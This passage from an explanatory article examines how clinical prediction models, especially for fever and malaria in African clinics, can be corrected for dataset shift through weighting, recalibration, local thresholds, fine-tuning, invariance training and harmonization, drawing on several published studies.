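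Developers can raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1 to limit the loss of effective sample size. A power of one half increases it to 520, but children then make up only 26% of the weighted data. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

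A large effective sample size does not prove that the weights are good. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) describes simulations in which two populations became steadily less alike. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with weights from a well-designed method, but only from 899 to 644 with weights from a model that did not capture the shift. The bias was four to seven times larger with the second set of weights.

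Experiments suggest that whether weighting helps depends on the model and the size of the shift. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict smoking in 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, then tested them on participants of a different age. Weighting improved a simple linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a more flexible method. Gradient boosting could already fit both age groups, so the weights only added noise, and it beat the linear model with or without a shift. In the simulations in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), weighting reduced errors when the shift was large and increased them when it was small.

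Weighting also can't correct a change in disease frequency. In the invented example of the hospital and the health post, a model that gave the hospital's patients more weight would still learn the hospital's 1.2% rather than the health post's 75%.

A clinic may have no records that describe its patients. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proposes using summary figures from published studies to shift the training data towards a reference population. Fever surveys could supply these figures for age and sex, but the survey in Njombe showed that they may not describe a particular clinic's patients.

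### Recalibrating on confirmed diagnoses

A clinic that can confirm some diagnoses no longer has to assume label shift to get the average risk right. Logistic recalibration replaces the model's probability p with a new one, p′:

log odds of p′ = a + b × log odds of p.

The intercept a raises or lowers every prediction, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. An analyst can update the intercept alone by fitting a logistic regression to the local patients with b fixed at 1, as *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes. Estimating a and b together in the regression updates both, as in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*.

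For a yes-or-no diagnosis, changing the intercept is the same operation as correcting the prior, but the clinic finds the size of the change differently. In an earlier example, 40% of a clinic's patients had malaria, but because of partial immunity, only 60% of those with malaria had the invented finding, instead of 80%. The model came from Lubango in September and October.

| Correction | Probability of malaria with the finding | Probability without it |
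| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 5% |
| Prior estimated from unlabelled patients (24%) | 46% | 8% |
| New intercept | 69% | 19% |
| New intercept and slope | 57% | 28% |
| Truth | 57% | 28% |

With the new intercept, the average prediction is correct, but the model still exaggerates the difference between patients with and without the finding. A slope of 0.56 removes this error. The fit is perfect only because the example has a single finding. With many findings, immunity might weaken some more than others, and one slope could not correct them all.

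These figures also assume that the clinic has tested a very large number of patients. With 100 patients, the standard error of the intercept would leave each patient's odds uncertain by about 27%, and the slope of 0.56 would have a standard error of 0.19. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that updating only the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when the slope had stayed stable and there were few current outcomes. Routine updates could also make predictions less stable. *Learning from drops* (2026) similarly recommends changing the intercept or slope while the model still ranks patients well, and re-estimating the effects of individual findings only when those effects have changed.

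The local diagnoses are essential, as a sepsis study shows. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained a model and fitted a recalibration formula on the same 1,226 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, then applied both unchanged to 280 patients in Nanjing. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved from 0.233 to 0.196, but the actual odds of death in Nanjing were still about a third of the predicted odds.

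Some of the original error came from the way Wang and colleagues trained the model, not from the move to China. They had weighted the Boston data so that deaths and survivals counted equally, which in effect set the prior probability of death at 50%. Retraining without these weights lowered the Brier score in Nanjing to 0.191 and hardly changed the AUC. The actual odds of death were then about 35% of the predicted odds. Nanjing's lower mortality (23.9%, against 34.5% in Boston) would by itself have put the actual odds at about 60% of the predicted odds, so correcting the prior would have removed only about half of the remaining error, measured in log odds. The Nanjing patients died less often despite having higher severity scores, which label shift can't explain.

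*Against reflexive recalibration* warns about cases like this. It argues that analysts should look for the cause of poor calibration before correcting it, and notes that there is no agreement on how local a "local" correction should be. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. For malaria, the timing of the correction also matters, since an intercept fitted in Lubango in September would be badly wrong by May.

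Corrections are hardest for small hospitals. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026) examines an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas, and concludes that adding data from elsewhere can help such sites. The added patients must resemble the local ones in the relevant respects, so dataset shift remains a problem.

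### Local thresholds and fine-tuning

If a clinic needs only a yes-or-no answer, it can leave the model's probabilities unchanged and choose a new threshold using local patients with confirmed diagnoses. If it has more data, it can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on local patients. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared these options for a model that detects COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests. They trained a model at each of four British hospital groups (trusts) and tested it at the other three. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85% with every threshold.

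| Trust where the model was tested | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, local threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUC, unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

Most of the failure at the new trusts came from the threshold, since setting it locally recovered nearly all the lost sensitivity, presumably with more false alarms. Fine-tuning improved the AUC by only 0.007 to 0.020, although it used half of each trust's training data, which in Portsmouth meant about 11,000 patients and 600 cases of COVID-19. In Bedfordshire, the team set the threshold with 236 patients, 30 of them with COVID-19. With 30 cases, a sensitivity of 85% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points,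 so a threshold set from so few patients is usable but rough.

The Bedfordshire results also weakly suggest that a small site may do better with a larger trust's model than with its own. A model trained there from scratch on 85 cases had an AUC of 0.902, lower than the averages for both the unchanged and the fine-tuned models from larger trusts. The test included only 29 cases, so these differences could easily be chance.

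The largest study of how much local data a model needs comes from American nursing homes. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether residents will need help with tasks such as washing and eating. Developers built the models from records in the veterans' health system, where 97% of the patients were men. Ngana and colleagues applied them to 843,836 residents of other nursing homes, most of them women. The table gives average AUCs for the models that do not use an earlier assessment of the resident.

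| Prediction for | Veterans | Nursing homes, unchanged | Nursing homes, adapted | Nursing homes, built from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same day | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| 3 months later | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 12 months later | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.682 |

Adaptation recovered about two-thirds of the loss at three months. A new model built from local data did no better, so the remaining loss was probably not a failure of the old model. These residents may be harder to predict, and a hospital cannot reasonably expect any correction to restore the original AUC.

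The adapted and new models performed almost identically because both had data from about 675,000 residents, so much that the old model contributed nothing. Ngana and colleagues also adapted the models with smaller portions of the training data, starting at 0.01%, or about 68 residents. Even relatively small portions improved performance, and larger ones brought diminishing returns. They do not report a minimum that would apply elsewhere.

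The results for models that use an earlier assessment look too good. After adaptation, the models had an AUC of 0.96 for every period, so they predicted a resident's condition a year ahead as well as on the same day. The study included only people with at least three consecutive years of assessments, whose condition may have changed little. An information leak would produce the same pattern.

### Training for invariance across sites

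Developers with data from several hospitals can try to build a model that needs no local correction. One common method trains a second network to predict each patient's hospital from the features that the diagnostic model computes, and penalises the diagnostic model whenever the prediction is right. This pushes the diagnostic model towards features that look alike across hospitals.

The method trains a model to discard information that identifies the hospital, which assumes that differences between the hospitals are irrelevant to the diagnosis. That assumption is false for fever. If 1 in 527 patients at one hospital has malaria and a third of patients at another do, any feature that reveals malaria also helps to identify the hospital, so the model would discard some of its information about malaria too. Dockès and colleagues found a similar loss in the UK Biobank, where removing the effect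 of age from the data worsened the predictions in every comparison, with or without a shift.

In benchmarks, ordinary training on pooled data has been hard to improve on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared it with eight methods designed for unfamiliar settings, using seven image datasets under identical conditions, and none did better overall. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) made a similar comparison with intensive care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the real X-rays, the specialised methods were not consistently better than ordinary training.

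Newer methods may have improved on this, but there is little sign of this in RARE25. One team trained its models to ignore which centre an image came from, and had an AUC of 0.78 in the development phase. The team that finished second used ordinary training and had an AUC of 0.77 in the same phase. The two entries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Pooling data from several sites does not guarantee better performance either. In the British COVID-19 study, a model trained on data from all four trusts had a lower AUC at three of them than the average for models trained at one other trust, even though its training data included patients from the trust where it was tested. Preprocessing may explain this. The team standardised the pooled training data as one set but each trust's test data separately, so the same blood count could have different standardised values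 in training and testing.

Harmonization changes the data instead of the model, so that the target's measurements follow the same distribution as the source's. Wang and colleagues harmonized the variables that differed most between Boston and Nanjing. The AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.023 across their two test groups, while the Brier score improved by up to 0.035. Their fixed recalibration formula had improved the Brier score in Nanjing by about as much (0.037) without affecting the AUC.

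Harmonization is suited to correcting differences between instruments, but it is the wrong correction when the patients themselves differ. Malaria lowers platelets, so a typical fever patient in Lubango in May may have a low count. If software rescaled the counts to make the clinic's average match a Chinese hospital's, a low count caused by malaria would look normal. A laboratory can tell whether a difference comes from the instruments or the patients by measuring the same blood samples on both instruments.

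For all these methods, Dockès and colleagues recommend that developers test a model on whole sites held out from training, and report its performance at the worst site as well as its average across sites.

### Which remedy suits a fever model

The table applies the remedies to a model trained on a series like Chongqing's and moved to an African clinic.

| Remedy | Local data needed | What must stay the same | Likely result for malaria |
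| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior correction | Disease frequencies | How each disease looks | Unreliable, with one malaria patient in the source |
| Importance weighting | Findings without diagnoses | Chance of disease given the findings | Wrong, because that chance differs greatly |
| Recalibration or a local threshold | About 100 patients or more with test results | The ranking of patients | Correct average risk, but no better ranking |
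| Fine-tuning | Hundreds to thousands with test results | Some useful patterns | Little gain over a new model |
| New model | Often thousands with test results | Nothing | Best, if the clinic can collect the data |

The models from Chinese and Japanese referral hospitals don't include malaria as a possible diagnosis, so the first three remedies have no malaria probability to correct. Importance weighting also fails because everyone in the Chongqing series was at least 14 years old, so the weight for a young child would be 0.70 divided by zero.

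Recalibration would be safe but almost useless. If a score can't distinguish malaria from other fevers, the best recalibration slope is zero, and every patient gets the clinic's average risk, which staff could estimate without the model from the share of last month's tests that were positive. Parts of such a model might still help with diseases that look similar in both places, such as some pneumonias, but the clinic would need confirmed local cases to find out.

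Corrections are much more promising when the source and target are alike. For a model built in Lubango, correcting the prior each season is easy and reasonable, preferably with a separate prior for each age group. A severity score such as UVA may need only a different threshold, as it did between Moshi and the FIEBRE sites. For blood films with an unfamiliar stain, retraining with a few hundred local images can be enough, as it was at Hospital A.

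For malaria, a test is usually more useful than any correction to the model. In Lubango in May and June, a perfectly corrected model still gives patients without the invented finding a 26% probability of malaria. A negative rapid test alone, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, gives a probability of 6%. Testing also supplies the labels needed for recalibration, so a clinic that tests everyone can update its prior every week at no extra cost.

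A model becomes useful for malaria when there are too few tests. Suppose a clinic in Lubango in September sees 100 fever patients, of whom 16 have malaria, and has only 38 tests. Testing 38 patients at random would find about 6 cases. Testing the 38 who have the invented finding would find about 13, if the test missed none. Choosing whom to test depends only on how the patients are ranked, so the clinic wouldn't need to correct any probabilities.

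After a negative malaria test, the nurse still has to decide who needs antibiotics or a hospital. A model could help most with this decision, but local data for it are the hardest to get because other causes of fever are hard to confirm. A model that predicts severe illness is easier to keep accurate than one that identifies the cause, because any clinic that can follow up with patients by telephone two weeks later can learn who died or went to hospital and use the answers to recalibrate the model.
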